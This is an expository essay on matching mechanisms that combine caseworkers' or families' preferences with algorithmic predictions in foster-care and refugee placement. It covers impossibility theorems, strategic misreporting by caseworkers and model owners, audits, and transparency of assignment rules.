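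Treating undominated homes as equally good ignores information about what the caseworkers want. Suppose Dee's caseworker prefers home 1 to home 2, while the algorithm prefers home 2 for her. Eli's caseworker prefers home 2, while the algorithm prefers home 1 for him. Both homes are undominated for both children, so the procedure may send Dee to home 2 and Eli to home 1. This is a unanimous matching, even though both caseworkers would prefer to swap.

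Unanimous Top Trading Cycles deals with this by adding a round of swaps. It starts from a unanimous matching and then runs Top Trading Cycles. Each child points to the caseworker's favourite among that child's undominated homes, and each home points to the child who holds it. Dee and Eli point to each other's homes, so they swap. Children trade only for undominated homes, so the number of children in such homes can't fall.

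The trades could also follow the algorithm's ranking. Dee and Eli would then stay where they were, since each already has the home the algorithm prefers for them. Both outcomes are unanimous, yet one gives the caseworkers everything they want and the other gives the algorithm its first choice for both children. The trading round, rather than unanimity, therefore determines how far the evaluation overrides the caseworkers here.

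### Why caseworkers gain by refusing homes

Highsmith proves that no mechanism can be strategy-proof and always produce a unanimous matching. The proof needs only two children and three homes. Both caseworkers rank the homes 1 > 2 > 3, and the algorithm ranks them 3 > 1 > 2 for both children.

Homes 1 and 3 are undominated because the caseworkers rank home 1 first and the algorithm ranks home 3 first. Home 1 dominates home 2, so every unanimous matching must put one child in home 1 and the other in home 3. Suppose the mechanism sends Gil to home 3. The table shows the results of honest reporting and of several false reports.

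| Reports | Fay gets | Gil gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both caseworkers are honest | home 1 | home 3 |
| Gil's caseworker accepts only home 2 | home 1 or 3 | home 2 |
| Gil's caseworker refuses only home 3 | home 3 | home 1 |
| Both caseworkers refuse home 3 | home 1 or 2 | the other of the two |

If Gil's caseworker claims that only home 2 is acceptable, it becomes Gil's only undominated home. Fay can have home 1 or home 3, so both children can be in undominated homes, and a unanimous matching has to put Gil in home 2. His caseworker prefers that to home 3 and so gains by lying. If the mechanism had sent Fay to home 3 instead, her caseworker could have done the same, and this is enough to prove the result.

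Gil's caseworker can do even better by refusing only home 3. This is a *truncation*, a misreport that labels less-liked options unacceptable when they are in fact acceptable. With home 3 off Gil's list, home 1 dominates home 2 and is his only undominated home. The only way to put both children in undominated homes is then to give home 1 to Gil and home 3 to Fay.

If both caseworkers refuse home 3, home 1 is the only undominated home for either child. One child gets it and the other gets home 2. By the caseworkers' own rankings, this is better than the honest result, which left home 2 empty even though Gil's caseworker preferred it to the home Gil got. A unanimous matching can therefore be inefficient for the caseworkers even when no swaps are left to make. Trading doesn't help, because Fay's caseworker has no reason to give up home 1, and home 2 is dominated for Gil.

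Suppose both caseworkers have refused home 3 and Gil has ended up in home 2. His caseworker can lie further and accept only home 1. If Fay's caseworker still accepts home 2, the mechanism can place both children only by giving home 1 to Gil. But if both caseworkers accept only home 1, one child gets no home, while two homes that are actually acceptable stand empty. Most caseworkers would presumably not take that risk with a child, which limits how far the lying can go. Still, a refusal is an easy lie to tell, because caseworkers sometimes have good reasons to reject a home and a supervisor may find it hard to tell a good reason from a pretext.

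This example depends on the right to refuse a home. If the caseworkers could only rank the homes, there would be a rule for Fay and Gil that is both strategy-proof and always unanimous, given these evaluations. The rule would give Fay her caseworker's favourite home. Gil would get home 3 or, if Fay had taken it, whichever of homes 1 and 2 his caseworker prefers.

Neither caseworker can gain by lying under this rule. Fay's caseworker always gets their first choice, and Gil's caseworker cannot change which homes are open to Gil by changing their report. Fay's home is always undominated. Gil's home is also undominated if he gets home 3, because the algorithm ranks it first. If Fay has home 3, Gil gets an undominated home unless his caseworker also ranks home 3 first. In that case home 3 is the only undominated home for each child, and only one of them can have it.

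The rule is lopsided, because Fay's caseworker decides everything for Fay while the algorithm usually decides for Gil. An agency could also hardly forbid caseworkers to refuse a home they know is dangerous for the child. It might instead accept a refusal only for reasons someone else can check, such as an allergy or a lack of step-free access.

### Picking from a shortlist

An agency can also give up unanimity. It could then take the children in a fixed order and let each child's caseworker choose between the algorithm's two highest-ranked remaining homes for that child. This applies the honest shortlist from the arbitration case to one child after another.

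In the example, the algorithm lists homes 3 and 1 for Fay, and her caseworker picks home 1. It then lists homes 3 and 2 for Gil, and his caseworker picks home 2. Neither caseworker can gain by lying, because neither can affect their own child's list. But the result is not a unanimous matching. Gil is in a dominated home, and moving him to home 3 would put both children in undominated homes.

The shortlist rule gives the agency honest rankings without sacrificing efficiency. The assignment it produces is Pareto efficient for all four rankings, the two caseworkers' and the two evaluations, which means that no other assignment is better on one of these rankings without being worse on another.

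For the first child, as with any honest shortlist, no other home is higher than the caseworker's pick on both rankings. Any other home would therefore be worse for that child on at least one ranking, so an assignment that is worse on no ranking must leave the child in the home the caseworker picked. The same argument applies to the second child, with the remaining homes, and to each later child in order. It works for lists of any length and any number of children.

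The impossibility result therefore rules out less than it may first appear to. An algorithm can restrict the caseworkers' choices as much as the agency likes without giving them a reason to lie or missing a change that all the rankings would favour. But the agency can't also guarantee that it has maximised the number of children in undominated homes. Whether that matters depends on why anyone would want the guarantee. Gil's home is dominated only because of home 1, which Fay has. Giving him home 1 would mean taking it from her, and his caseworker considers home 3 worse than his current home.

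The argument for honesty has one practical weakness: it assumes that each caseworker has only one child in the queue. According to Highsmith's 2026 study of caseloads, the median US caseworker receives about four cases a quarter. Suppose a caseworker has the first and third children in the queue. The first child would do slightly better in home 1 than in home 2, while the third would do much better in home 1. If the second child's caseworker is going to pick home 3, the caseworker with two children may take home 2 for the first child to save home 1 for the third. An agency could reduce this problem by placing each caseworker's children far apart in the order, or by not telling caseworkers the order.

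### Lies that are not obvious

A mechanism may work tolerably well even if lying sometimes helps, as long as people are unlikely to notice the opportunity. Highsmith uses a test by the economists Peter Troyan and Thayer Morrill, who call some lies *obvious manipulations*. The test compares the best and worst results of lying with the best and worst results of honesty, across everything the other parties might report. The lie is an obvious manipulation if its best result is better than honesty's best, or if its worst result is better than honesty's worst. The idea is that people who can't work out how a mechanism behaves in every case may still notice its best and worst results.

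Fay and Gil's caseworkers have an obvious manipulation under any unanimous mechanism. If both report honestly, either child may end up in home 3. If a caseworker refuses home 3, the child still gets a home, because the other child can occupy only one of homes 1 and 2. So the worst result of refusing is home 2, which is better than home 3, the worst result of reporting honestly.

Highsmith finds that Serial Dictatorship with Indifference is not obviously manipulable when homes do not outnumber children, because a caseworker who refuses a home then risks leaving the child without one. Suppose there are two children and two homes, both caseworkers prefer home 1, and the algorithm prefers home 2 for both children. If both caseworkers report honestly, each child gets a home. A caseworker who falsely refuses home 2 guarantees their child home 1 if the other caseworker is honest. But if the other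 caseworker also refuses home 2 and the other child comes first in the order, the caseworker's own child gets no home, whereas the worst result of reporting honestly is home 2.

Lying also cannot improve on the best result of honesty. A caseworker's favourite home is always undominated, so an honest caseworker can still get it. When there are at least as many children as homes, there are enough other children to fill all the other homes. If each of those children's caseworkers accepts only one of the other homes, and together they cover all of them, the honest caseworker gets their first choice.

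The worst-case half of this argument depends on caseworkers not knowing the order. In the example with two homes, a caseworker who knew that their child came first could refuse home 2 without risk, and the advantage of lying would be obvious again. So the agency would have to draw the order by lot after collecting the rankings, or keep it secret.

The test also ignores how likely the extremes are. In the same example, a caseworker whose colleagues have always been honest has good reason to refuse home 2, since the bad result requires a colleague to lie too. Caseworkers who use a mechanism every week would learn how their colleagues behave, and might share what they learn. A mechanism that passes the test therefore offers some protection against manipulation by newcomers, but probably much less against manipulation by experienced staff.

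### The simulations

Highsmith tested the mechanisms on simulated caseworkers. The average stability of placements was 50.5 per cent when the caseworkers chose in turn under an ordinary serial dictatorship, 68.5 per cent under Serial Dictatorship with Indifference, 75.3 per cent under Unanimous Top Trading Cycles and 69.4 per cent under an adaptive variant.

These gains are large, but the 6.8-point lead of Unanimous Top Trading Cycles over Serial Dictatorship with Indifference is better seen as the result of a stronger override than as a benefit of trading itself. In the simulations, the children's trades follow the algorithm's ranking instead of the caseworkers'. The algorithm ranks homes by predicted stability, so a mechanism whose final trades follow that ranking should do well on stability.

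The accuracy of the algorithm's predictions is a more basic issue. One variant of the simulation adds noise to the predictions. Another is supposed to let caseworkers correct the algorithm's errors, but the formula for the correction contradicts the written description, so it is hard to know what this variant tests.

In the example of Fay and Gil, which method works better depends on whether the algorithm or the caseworkers are right about the homes. Suppose the algorithm is right, and a placement has an 80 per cent chance of lasting in home 3, 70 per cent in home 1 and 30 per cent in home 2. The unanimous matching uses homes 3 and 1, so the average chance is 75 per cent. If the caseworkers take turns choosing freely, they use homes 1 and 2, and the average is 50 per cent. Now suppose the caseworkers are right, and the chances are 80 per cent in home 1, 70 per cent in home 2 and 30 per cent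 in home 3. The unanimous matching then averages 55 per cent, and the caseworkers' free choice averages 75 per cent.

Unanimity therefore lowers the children's welfare when the caseworkers are more accurate than the algorithm. Treating the two rankings equally doesn't prevent this, because a bad ranking can make a home undominated just as a good one can, and a single ranking that mistakenly places a home high is enough. Replacing unanimity with a shortlist doesn't avoid the problem either. With lists of two, the result here is the same as when the caseworkers choose freely, so it is good only if the caseworkers, rather than the algorithm, are right.

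Another of Highsmith's simulations uses national data and deals with matching children and homes by race. The new mechanisms produced gains of 7.8 to 8.6 percentage points, at least three quarters of the maximum possible gain of 10.4. These gains are less than half as large as those in the main simulation, which is a reason not to treat the main figures as a forecast for a real agency.

Evidence about real caseworkers is still missing. The abstract of the August 2025 version refers to an experiment that elicits their preferences and to gains that the paper will "empirically demonstrate". But that version is a preliminary draft, and Highsmith had not yet run the experiment. The draft's conclusion also repeats figures from an earlier version. The August 2025 draft was still the latest version in May 2026.

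### Finding out which side to trust

Caseworkers' preferences may not be a good guide to what is best for children. *Improving and Balancing Task Allocation with Market Design* deals with an earlier step, in which an agency decides which caseworker handles which child. Many agencies give each new case to the caseworker who has gone longest without one. Highsmith designs a mechanism that considers caseworkers' preferences while keeping their workloads roughly equal, but warns that these preferences "may be only loosely related to child outcomes".

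An example from that paper has two caseworkers and two types of case. Each caseworker scores 2 for productivity, meaning the stability of the resulting placements, on one type and 1 on the other. Rotation gives both an even mix, so the average is 1.5. If both prefer the type they are good at, following their preferences raises the average to 2. If both prefer the type they are bad at, perhaps because it takes less effort, following their preferences makes them happier but lowers the average to 1.

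Highsmith proposes finding out in advance which of these is closer to the truth. Rotation assigns cases to caseworkers more or less at random, so an agency can already estimate from its records how well different caseworkers do with different types of case. It then needs only a one-question survey of which type each caseworker prefers. In simulations with about twenty caseworkers, this method correctly predicted whether the new mechanism would help or harm productivity about 90 per cent of the time.

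The method doesn't carry over easily to the choice of homes. Caseworkers choose homes deliberately, so an agency's records mostly cover homes that looked suitable to somebody. A home may have a good record because caseworkers sent only easy children there. An algorithm trained on such records may have the same blind spot. Comparing its accuracy with the caseworkers' would require some placements that neither had selected, and agencies would be reluctant to experiment on children in that way.

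An agency with a good measure of accuracy could divide the decisions between caseworkers and the algorithm instead of combining their rankings for every child. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (2025) proposes a system called CoMatch, which makes only the matches it is most confident about and leaves the rest to a person. It also optimises how many matches to leave. In a study with 800 participants, the combination outperformed both the participants alone and the algorithm alone.

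At a foster-care agency, the algorithm would completely override the caseworkers for some children and not at all for others. If it selects its matches before the caseworkers report anything, no caseworker can regain control of an easy case by lying about it. The caseworkers could then take turns choosing homes for the remaining children, again with no reason to lie. However, the approach relies on the algorithm accurately estimating when it is likely to be right. It could go badly wrong for a child with an unusual need that the database doesn't record, because the algorithm's confidence estimate might be high precisely because that fact is missing.

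### Children who arrive one at a time

So far, all the children have been waiting for a home at the same time. In practice, a child who has just left a dangerous home usually needs a place the same day, and the agency doesn't know who will arrive tomorrow. This rules out using Serial Dictatorship with Indifference directly, as Highsmith (2026) points out in *How to Use Prices for Efficient Online Matching*. The procedure could give Ana home 2 only because the agency already knew that Ben would need home 1. If Ana has to move in before Ben arrives, the procedure has no way to choose between her two undominated homes.

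The same paper offers a replacement that estimates what later children will need. It gives each child an allowance of artificial money and prices a home higher if later children are likely to need it. When children arrive one at a time, each gets the cheapest of the homes that are equally good for them. Ana would go to home 2 if children like Ben were common enough to make home 1 more expensive.

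Highsmith tested this in a small simulation with two homes. Half the children could live in either home, and the other half only in home a. If a flexible child arrives first and is placed in home a, a child who can live only there may not be placed. With one arrival in each of four periods, the pricing method placed 87 per cent of the children, while choosing at random among equally good homes placed 76 per cent. With 25 arrivals per period, the figures were 92 and 82 per cent. Highsmith ran only 25 simulated markets of each size, and the random rule is a simplified stand-in for what real organisations do.

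A US non-profit that finds temporary host homes for children at risk inspired the simulation. When a child needs a place, the non-profit texts every host home, and the first to reply usually gets the child. As of April 2026, Highsmith had planned but not run an experiment in which real caseworkers would match children to host homes.

The pricing method is nearly strategy-proof when many children arrive in each period, because a single report then has almost no effect on prices. It doesn't prevent false refusals, though, because the guarantee applies to a child for whom two homes really are equally good. If the agency declares home 1 and home 3 equally good because both are undominated, Gil's caseworker still prefers home 1 and can refuse home 3 to keep Gil from being sent there.

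The shortlist rule works better when children arrive one at a time. The algorithm lists the best free homes for today's child and the caseworker picks one, which requires no information about tomorrow's child. The caseworker has no reason to refuse a home falsely, at least if they have no other children waiting. But the rule doesn't reserve home 1 for a child who can live nowhere else. The agency could remove such a home from the list whenever the algorithm predicts that a child who needs it will arrive, provided that today's caseworker can't influence that decision.

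## When the algorithm's owner can also misreport

The foster-care results so far assumed that only the caseworkers could lie. But the algorithm's owner, perhaps the agency or a company it has hired, may also care where the children go and may be able to adjust the predictions. Each child's home then depends on rankings from two interested parties. Economists first encountered this kind of problem in two-sided matching, where the members of two groups rank each other.

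### Two sides that both report

Suppose a scheme places refugees with volunteer hosts. Hana and Ivo need a host, and Jude and Kim each have room for one guest. All four would rather have either match than none, but each is allowed to refuse anyone.

| Person | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Hana (guest) | Jude | Kim |
| Ivo (guest) | Kim | Jude |
| Jude (host) | Ivo | Hana |
| Kim (host) | Hana | Ivo |

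A matching is *stable* if nobody would refuse their partner and no guest and host would both rather have each other than what they got. Two matchings are stable here. One gives both guests their first choice, and the other gives both hosts theirs.

If the rule picks the stable matching that the guests prefer, Jude gets Hana. But if Jude falsely refuses Hana, the only stable matching is the one that the hosts prefer, and Jude gets Ivo, whom Jude prefers. If the rule instead favours the hosts, Hana can refuse Kim and get Jude. So any stable rule here gives someone a reason to lie. In *The Economics of Matching*, Roth (1982) proved that, in general, no procedure can always produce a stable matching and also give everyone a reason to be honest. Deferred acceptance always produces a stable matching, but only the side that works down its lists can never gain by lying.

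Giving up most of stability doesn't help much. *An Impossibility Theorem in Matching Problems* (Takagi and Serizawa, 2006; journal version 2010) proves that no strategy-proof rule can both match any two people who rank each other first and leave unmatched anyone who would rather stay unmatched. Every stable rule does both, so Roth's result follows from this one.

The same four people are enough for a proof. Suppose a strategy-proof rule meets the condition. Each person's second choice ranks them first. Hana, for example, could secure Kim by ranking Kim first, so the rule must give Hana Kim or better when Hana reports honestly. The same is true of the others, so all four have partners and the outcome is one of the two stable matchings. Suppose it is the guests' favourite, in which Jude is matched with Hana.

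Suppose Jude would accept only Ivo. Jude can't get Ivo, because then a Jude with the preferences in the table would gain by refusing Hana. Jude can't get Hana either, because Jude could avoid her by claiming to want no guest. So Jude stays unmatched. But Hana could still secure Kim, and Ivo could still secure Jude, so each must get a host at least that good. With Jude unmatched, both would have to get Kim, which is impossible. If the rule starts from the hosts' favourite, the same argument works with guests and hosts swapped.

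Takagi and Serizawa found a strategy-proof rule that meets a weaker condition, which applies only when everyone's wishes fit together, but the rule rarely matches mutual favourites. Restricting preferences also avoids the impossibility, as it did with single-peaked rankings. Kongo and Matsubae (2007), in *Strategy-proof mechanisms and uniqueness of matching*, describe a restricted set of preferences on which a rule is always strategy-proof if it meets the stronger condition and forces no unwanted partner on anyone.

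The right to refuse matters here, as it did for Fay and Gil's caseworkers. *Minimizing Instability in Two-Sided Strategy-Proof Matching Mechanisms via Linear Programming* (Sugano, 2025) assumes that everyone prefers any partner to none. Under that assumption, a rule can be stable and strategy-proof for everybody when there are two people on each side. It matches mutual favourites if there are any, and otherwise gives one particular guest their first choice. Sugano's computations show that with three on each side, every strategy-proof rule that doesn't use chance sometimes leaves at least two guest–host pairs who prefer each other to their assigned partners.

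### Rules that require agreement

Sugano's small case works because only two complete matchings are possible. In *Royal Processions*, Bade and Root (2023) list all the efficient strategy-proof rules for an even simpler choice, whether two people pair up or stay single. When both prefer the same outcome, an efficient rule must choose it, so rules can differ only in what they choose for each of the two possible disagreements. This allows four rules, all of them strategy-proof.

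| Rule | Only the first person wants to pair up | Only the second person wants to pair up |
|---|---|---|
| The first person decides | pair | single |
| The second person decides | single | pair |
| Either can bring it about | pair | pair |
| Both must agree | single | single |

Under the last rule, the hospital operated only if the doctor and the program both recommended surgery. A foster-care agency could safely use this rule to decide whether to move a child from her current home to one particular new home, even if the algorithm's owner had a large stake in the result.

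This doesn't carry over to larger groups. With more than two people who may pair up freely, Bade and Root find that only sequential dictatorships are both efficient and prevent any group from gaining by lying together. In a sequential dictatorship, one person picks a partner or stays single, then another picks from whoever is left, and earlier picks can determine who goes next. Nobody can refuse to be picked, except possibly among the last two people, who may use any of the four rules above. Part of the proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

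### Combining two rankings of the same homes

In the foster-care model, homes have no say, and the algorithm's owner provides the second ranking for every child. Highsmith asks whether an agency can combine the two rankings in a way that keeps both the caseworkers and the owner reasonably honest.

The agency first uses an *aggregation rule*, such as a Borda count, to combine the caseworker's ranking and the evaluation for each child into one ranking without ties. It then uses a mechanism, such as a serial dictatorship, to assign homes as if the combined rankings were the children's own preferences. The mechanism must be efficient and strategy-proof with respect to the combined rankings. Highsmith adds three conditions.

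- The *weak Pareto principle* applies to the aggregation rule. If the caseworker and the algorithm both rank one home above another, the combined ranking must do so too. A home that both accept must stay acceptable, and a home that both refuse must stay unacceptable.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* applies to the mechanism and has two parts. Reordering a child's combined ranking must change nobody's home, provided that no home moves from below the child's own home to above it. And if a new ranking moves a child into an empty home and leaves the old one empty, the other children must stay where they are.
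- *Group robustness* limits lying. If a caseworker's lie gets their child a home they like better, some other child must end up in a home that the other child's caseworker likes less. Likewise, if the owner falsifies one child's evaluation and gets that child a home the true evaluation ranks higher, some other child must end up worse off by the evaluations.

Group robustness is weaker than strategy-proofness, since it allows profitable lies that hurt someone else. Highsmith reasons that caseworkers are supposed to do right by all children and by their colleagues, so they might resist a lie that takes a good home from another child but not one that harms nobody.

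The theorem is that, when there are at least two more homes than children, a mechanism that meets the other conditions is group robust only if the same party always fills the top n places in the combined ranking, where n is the number of children. Lower places never matter, because the other children can't take all the homes in the top n. The converse also holds, because nobody can gain by lying under a dictatorship.

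### One child

With a single child, the mechanism assigns the top home in the combined ranking. There is no other child to harm, so group robustness rules out every profitable lie. The mechanism therefore takes two rankings and returns one home, and neither party can gain by lying. With at least three homes, the two-voter Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies, and the weak Pareto principle provides the efficiency that its proof needs.

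Highsmith's proof differs from the menu argument. Suppose the caseworker ranks three homes 1 > 2 > 3 and the algorithm ranks them 2 > 1 > 3. Both rank home 3 last, so the child goes to home 1 or home 2. Say it is home 2.

1. Let the caseworker report 1 > 3 > 2. The child can't go to home 1, because the original caseworker would then gain by sending this report. Home 3 is also impossible, because both rankings put home 1 above it. So the child still goes to home 2.
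2. Let the algorithm's ranking change to 2 > 3 > 1. The child still goes to home 2, because otherwise an owner with this true ranking would report 2 > 1 > 3.
3. Now let the caseworker report any ranking at all. If the child went anywhere but home 2, a caseworker who ranked home 2 last would send that report to avoid it.

So the child goes to home 2 whenever the algorithm ranks it first, which means the owner controls home 2. If the child had gone to home 1 at the start, the caseworker would control home 1 by the same steps.

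The argument works for any two homes. Whenever the caseworker and the algorithm put different homes first, either the caseworker controls the caseworker's first choice or the owner controls the algorithm's. But the two parties can't control different homes, because each could rank theirs first and the child can't live in both. Since the owner controls home 2, the caseworker controls neither home 1 nor home 3. Applying the argument to homes 1 and 3, then again with the two homes swapped, shows that the owner controls both.

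The last step needs a third home. With only two, the owner and the caseworker could both control home 2, so the child would go there if either wanted it. This is the third rule in Bade and Root's table. But if both parties may refuse homes, "no placement" counts as a third outcome, so two homes are enough for a dictatorship.

### More children

Highsmith extends the result by induction, adding one child at a time. Take two children, Lea and Max, and four homes. Each child's caseworker and the algorithm rank home 1 first for that child, and the mechanism gives it to Lea. For Max, the caseworker ranks home 2 next, while the algorithm ranks home 3 next. Placing Max is now the single-child case, with homes 2, 3 and 4 left, so one party must control the choice.

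The party that controls the top place must also control the choice among homes 2, 3 and 4. Suppose instead that the caseworker controlled the top place and the owner controlled that choice. If the caseworker ranked home 2 first and the algorithm ranked home 3 first, the combined ranking would have to put each of those homes above the other. With a third child, homes 1 and 2 go to the other two children and the argument repeats. Each round needs three homes for the last child, so the argument requires two more homes than children.

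This works only if the lies told about Max harm no one else, because group robustness allows lies that do. The mechanism is strategy-proof for the combined rankings, so Max's own ranking can't change his menu. Home 1 isn't on that menu, because he would have got it if it were. So Lea keeps home 1 whatever Max's caseworker or the owner reports, and the lies don't harm her.

The argument therefore doesn't need the independence condition when there are only one or two children. With three, the mechanism might in principle respond to a change in Max's ranking by swapping the other two children between homes 1 and 2. One of them would be worse off, so the lie would be excused. Independence forbids the swap, because Max only moves between homes that nobody else occupies. If the agency wanted to rule out every profitable lie, including those that harm others, it could drop the independence condition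 and the mechanism would still be a dictatorship.

Highsmith calls the condition "relatively innocuous" but accepts that a weaker one might be enough. The condition excludes some reasonable mechanisms, such as a sequential dictatorship in which the first child's home determines who chooses next. The conclusion holds for those too, since the last child to choose can't affect anyone else.

The draft's proof has a gap that can be closed. To extend it from one child to several, Highsmith adds a child who accepts only one extra home, but doesn't consider what happens if the first child's caseworker or the owner also wants that home. A safer assumption is that every home is unacceptable for the other children in both rankings, so those children can't gain or lose. With this change, and the menu argument for Lea and Max, the theorem holds.

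However, the theorem doesn't fully support Highsmith's conclusion that any appealing way of combining the rankings is open to manipulation. It doesn't cover combined rankings with ties, which Serial Dictatorship with Indifference uses, although that mechanism runs into the earlier impossibility result for unanimous matchings. Highsmith also notes that foster homes almost never outnumber children, so the condition of a surplus would usually fail in practice. But if both parties can refuse homes, the problem can arise even without a surplus, because every child but one might be impossible to place. The one-child argument then applies to any agency with two homes and shows that one party must control at least the top place.

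Highsmith also conjectures that, even if the owner never lies, the agency might have to simply follow caseworkers' rankings to prevent them from lying. The shortlist is a counterexample, at least if caseworkers can't refuse the homes they are offered. The combined ranking can put the algorithm's two favourite homes first and the others after them, with each group in the caseworker's order. This satisfies the weak Pareto principle. If the children then take turns, no caseworker can gain by lying, even though the algorithm decides which homes come first. So the limit on the override comes from the owner's ability to lie.

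### What the owner's lie looks like

Highsmith proposes a combined ranking that puts a child's undominated homes first, then the dominated ones, again keeping the caseworker's order within each group. Suppose Lea has already taken home 1, and Max's caseworker ranks the homes 1 > 2 > 3. The table gives the predicted chance that a placement for Max would last.

| Home | Caseworker's rank | Honest prediction | Altered prediction |
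|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (taken) | first | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | second | 70% | 55% |
| 3 | third | 80% | 80% |

With honest predictions, the algorithm's ranking is the reverse of the caseworker's, so all three homes are undominated. The combined ranking is 1 > 2 > 3, and Max gets home 2. The owner would rather send him to home 3, so the owner lowers the prediction for home 2 from 70 to 55 per cent. Home 1 now beats home 2 on both rankings, so home 2 drops to the bottom and Max goes to home 3. Lea is unaffected, so group robustness fails.

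The lie would be hard to spot afterwards because the false figure concerns a home Max never lived in. The prediction for the home he got is accurate, so an audit that only compared predictions with how placements turned out would find nothing wrong in his case.

This owner lies to get Max the home that their own honest predictions rate best. Highsmith worries that caseworkers couldn't be sure whether they were seeing true predictions or strategic distortions, and that this could raise serious legal and ethical concerns. A company that ran home 3 and earned a fee for each child would have a worse motive for the same lie. Nor does the owner have to think of it as lying. An engineer who tries several versions of a model on the caseworkers' rankings, and keeps the one with the most pleasing assignments, is also choosing the evaluation to suit the outcome. (Predictions can be wrong without anyone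 steering them, but that is a separate problem.)

### Fixing the model in advance

An obvious reply is that the agency could constrain the owner by fixing and publishing the model before collecting any rankings from caseworkers, and having someone audit it later. The evaluation would then be fixed instead of serving as the owner's ballot, and a shortlist would be enough to keep the caseworkers honest.

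Manipulation is much harder when the owner must settle the predictions first. To steer Max to home 3, the owner had to know that Max's caseworker preferred home 1 to home 2 and that Lea would take home 1. An owner who settles the predictions first has to guess both.

But caseworkers' preferences may be easy to guess. If most of them like homes near the office, an owner who wants children placed elsewhere can build a model that slightly underrates nearby homes, then leave it unchanged. Fixing the model early stops the owner from tailoring predictions to each case, but the choice of model is still a one-time report by the owner. The evaluation is a fixed fact only if someone without a stake chose the model, or if an audit could expose the slant.

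An auditor could check how many of the placements that were given a 55 per cent chance of lasting did last. If 70 per cent did, the model's predictions for those homes are too low. But agencies send few children to homes with low predictions, so evidence is scarcest where an owner has pushed the figures down. The auditor could also retrain the model from the original data and compare the result with the published version. That would catch altered figures, but not a biased choice of data.

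Publishing the predictions early can help caseworkers lie if the mechanism rewards lying. Gil's caseworker gained by refusing home 3, and knowing that the algorithm ranked it first would have made that strategy easier to find. The agency could instead publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the predictions before the caseworkers report, and the predictions afterwards. Anyone could then check that the two match. A shortlist doesn't need this precaution, because knowing the predictions doesn't help a caseworker choose dishonestly.

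### Checking that the agency followed its own rule

Even with an honest model, caseworkers have to trust that the agency ran the procedure it announced. In 2020, Boston's public schools wrongly rejected dozens of students from the city's most prestigious exam schools. A student's tutor uncovered the error after noticing that the official admissions scores didn't fit the student's grades. A similar error occurred in 2023, despite an external audit. In Chicago, privileged treatment of some applicants came to light only through an audit of the 2016–17 admissions. Möller (2026) uses these cases in *Transparent matching mechanisms* to ask which procedures an authority could depart from without any participant being able to tell.

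In Möller's model, an authority announces a strategy-proof rule, collects everyone's rankings and publishes an assignment. Participants know the rule, the priorities and their own ranking, but not the rankings of others. A departure from the rule is *safe* if, for each participant, some set of rankings from the others could have produced the published assignment under the rule. A rule is *transparent* if no departure from it is safe. These definitions cover both deliberate departures and mistakes.

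Top Trading Cycles fails this test. In the earlier example, Dee and Eli each held the home that the other's caseworker preferred. If each also has top priority for the home they hold, the rule requires a swap. If the agency skips the swap, Dee's caseworker sees that Eli kept his home and can suppose that Eli's caseworker wanted it. Eli's caseworker can suppose the same about Dee, so neither has grounds for complaint, although both would have liked to trade.

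Möller proves that an efficient strategy-proof rule is transparent only if it is a sequential dictatorship. Under such a rule, each participant can work out from the published assignment who chose before them and what was left. If they didn't get their favourite of what was left, they know the rule wasn't followed. Deferred acceptance is transparent only when it reduces to a serial dictatorship. Otherwise, the owner can depart from it unnoticed, but only if the result is also stable, because each applicant can check whether a place they wanted went to someone with lower priority.

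Participants could also pool what they know. Möller cites work with Aram Grigoryan in which two people's information is enough to detect any departure from the Boston mechanism. Under deferred acceptance or Top Trading Cycles, detection often takes everybody's information. But the Boston mechanism rewards lying, so an agency might have to choose between a rule that is easy to check and one that discourages lying.

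Möller's participants know the priorities, but a caseworker may never see the algorithm's predictions. If the agency offers each caseworker the algorithm's two best remaining homes, a caseworker who hasn't seen the predictions can't tell an honest list from a doctored one. If the agency publishes the order of choice and shows caseworkers the fixed predictions for the child they are placing, they can reconstruct the list themselves once they know which homes earlier children took. They don't need the predictions for any other child.

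## Refugee placement with a minimum predicted employment rate

A foster-care agency that uses shortlists limits the choice for each child separately. A government placing refugees may care more about an average, such as the share who find work. It could let some families go to cities where they will struggle to find jobs, as long as others make up for it. In *Combining Outcome-Based and Preference-Based Matching*, Acharya, Bansak and Hainmueller (2020) design a rule in which the government sets a minimum for average predicted employment and the families choose their cities in turn within that limit.

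Each family is an operator, and the system is a statistical model that predicts how likely each family is to find work in each city. We assume at first that the predictions are fixed, so only the families can misreport. Each family cares only about which city it is placed in, so this is private assignment and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply.

### How the rule works

The government takes the families in a random order and gives each one the city it ranks highest among those that pass two tests. The city must have a free place, and sending the family there must still leave a way to place the remaining families so that the average predicted employment rate over all families reaches the minimum. For the second test, a computer finds the placement of the remaining families with the highest total predicted employment, which is a standard problem with fast algorithms.

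Suppose two families both prefer city A to city B, each city has one place, and family 1 chooses first. The model predicts these chances of employment:

| | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| Family 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Family 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

If family 1 goes to A, family 2 has to go to B and the average predicted employment rate is 0.30. If family 1 goes to B, the average is 0.55. Family 1 can therefore have A if the minimum is 0.30, but has to go to B, whatever ranking it reports, if the minimum is above 0.30 and no higher than 0.55. No placement can meet a minimum above 0.55.

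If the minimum is zero, the rule is an ordinary serial dictatorship. At the highest feasible minimum, the predictions determine everything except ties. When there are many families and cities, the government can choose almost any level of override between these extremes.

Unlike a shortlist, the rule can deny a family the city where its predicted employment is highest. For example, the predictions could instead be 0.5 in A and 0.4 in B for family 1, and 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B for family 2. With a minimum rate of 0.5 across both families, family 1 has to go to B, although it prefers A and its predicted employment is higher there. The government can't truthfully tell family 1 that the override is for its own good, because it helps only family 2.

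### Why families have no reason to lie

A family's menu is the set of cities that pass both tests when its turn comes. The menu is never empty, because every earlier choice had to leave some way of reaching the minimum. The menu depends on the predictions, the minimum and what earlier families chose, and the family's own ranking affects none of these. An honest family gets its favourite city on the menu, so it couldn't get a better one by lying.

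The result is also efficient among the assignments that meet the minimum. Suppose another such assignment were better for some families and worse for none, and take the first family in the order that would be better off. If families have no ties in their rankings, every family before it would be in the same city under both assignments, so the better city was on this family's menu. The family would then have chosen that city, so no such assignment exists.

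The assignment is also efficient when the model's rankings are counted alongside the families' own. Any different assignment that lowered no family's predicted employment would also meet the minimum, so by the same argument at least one family would rank it lower.

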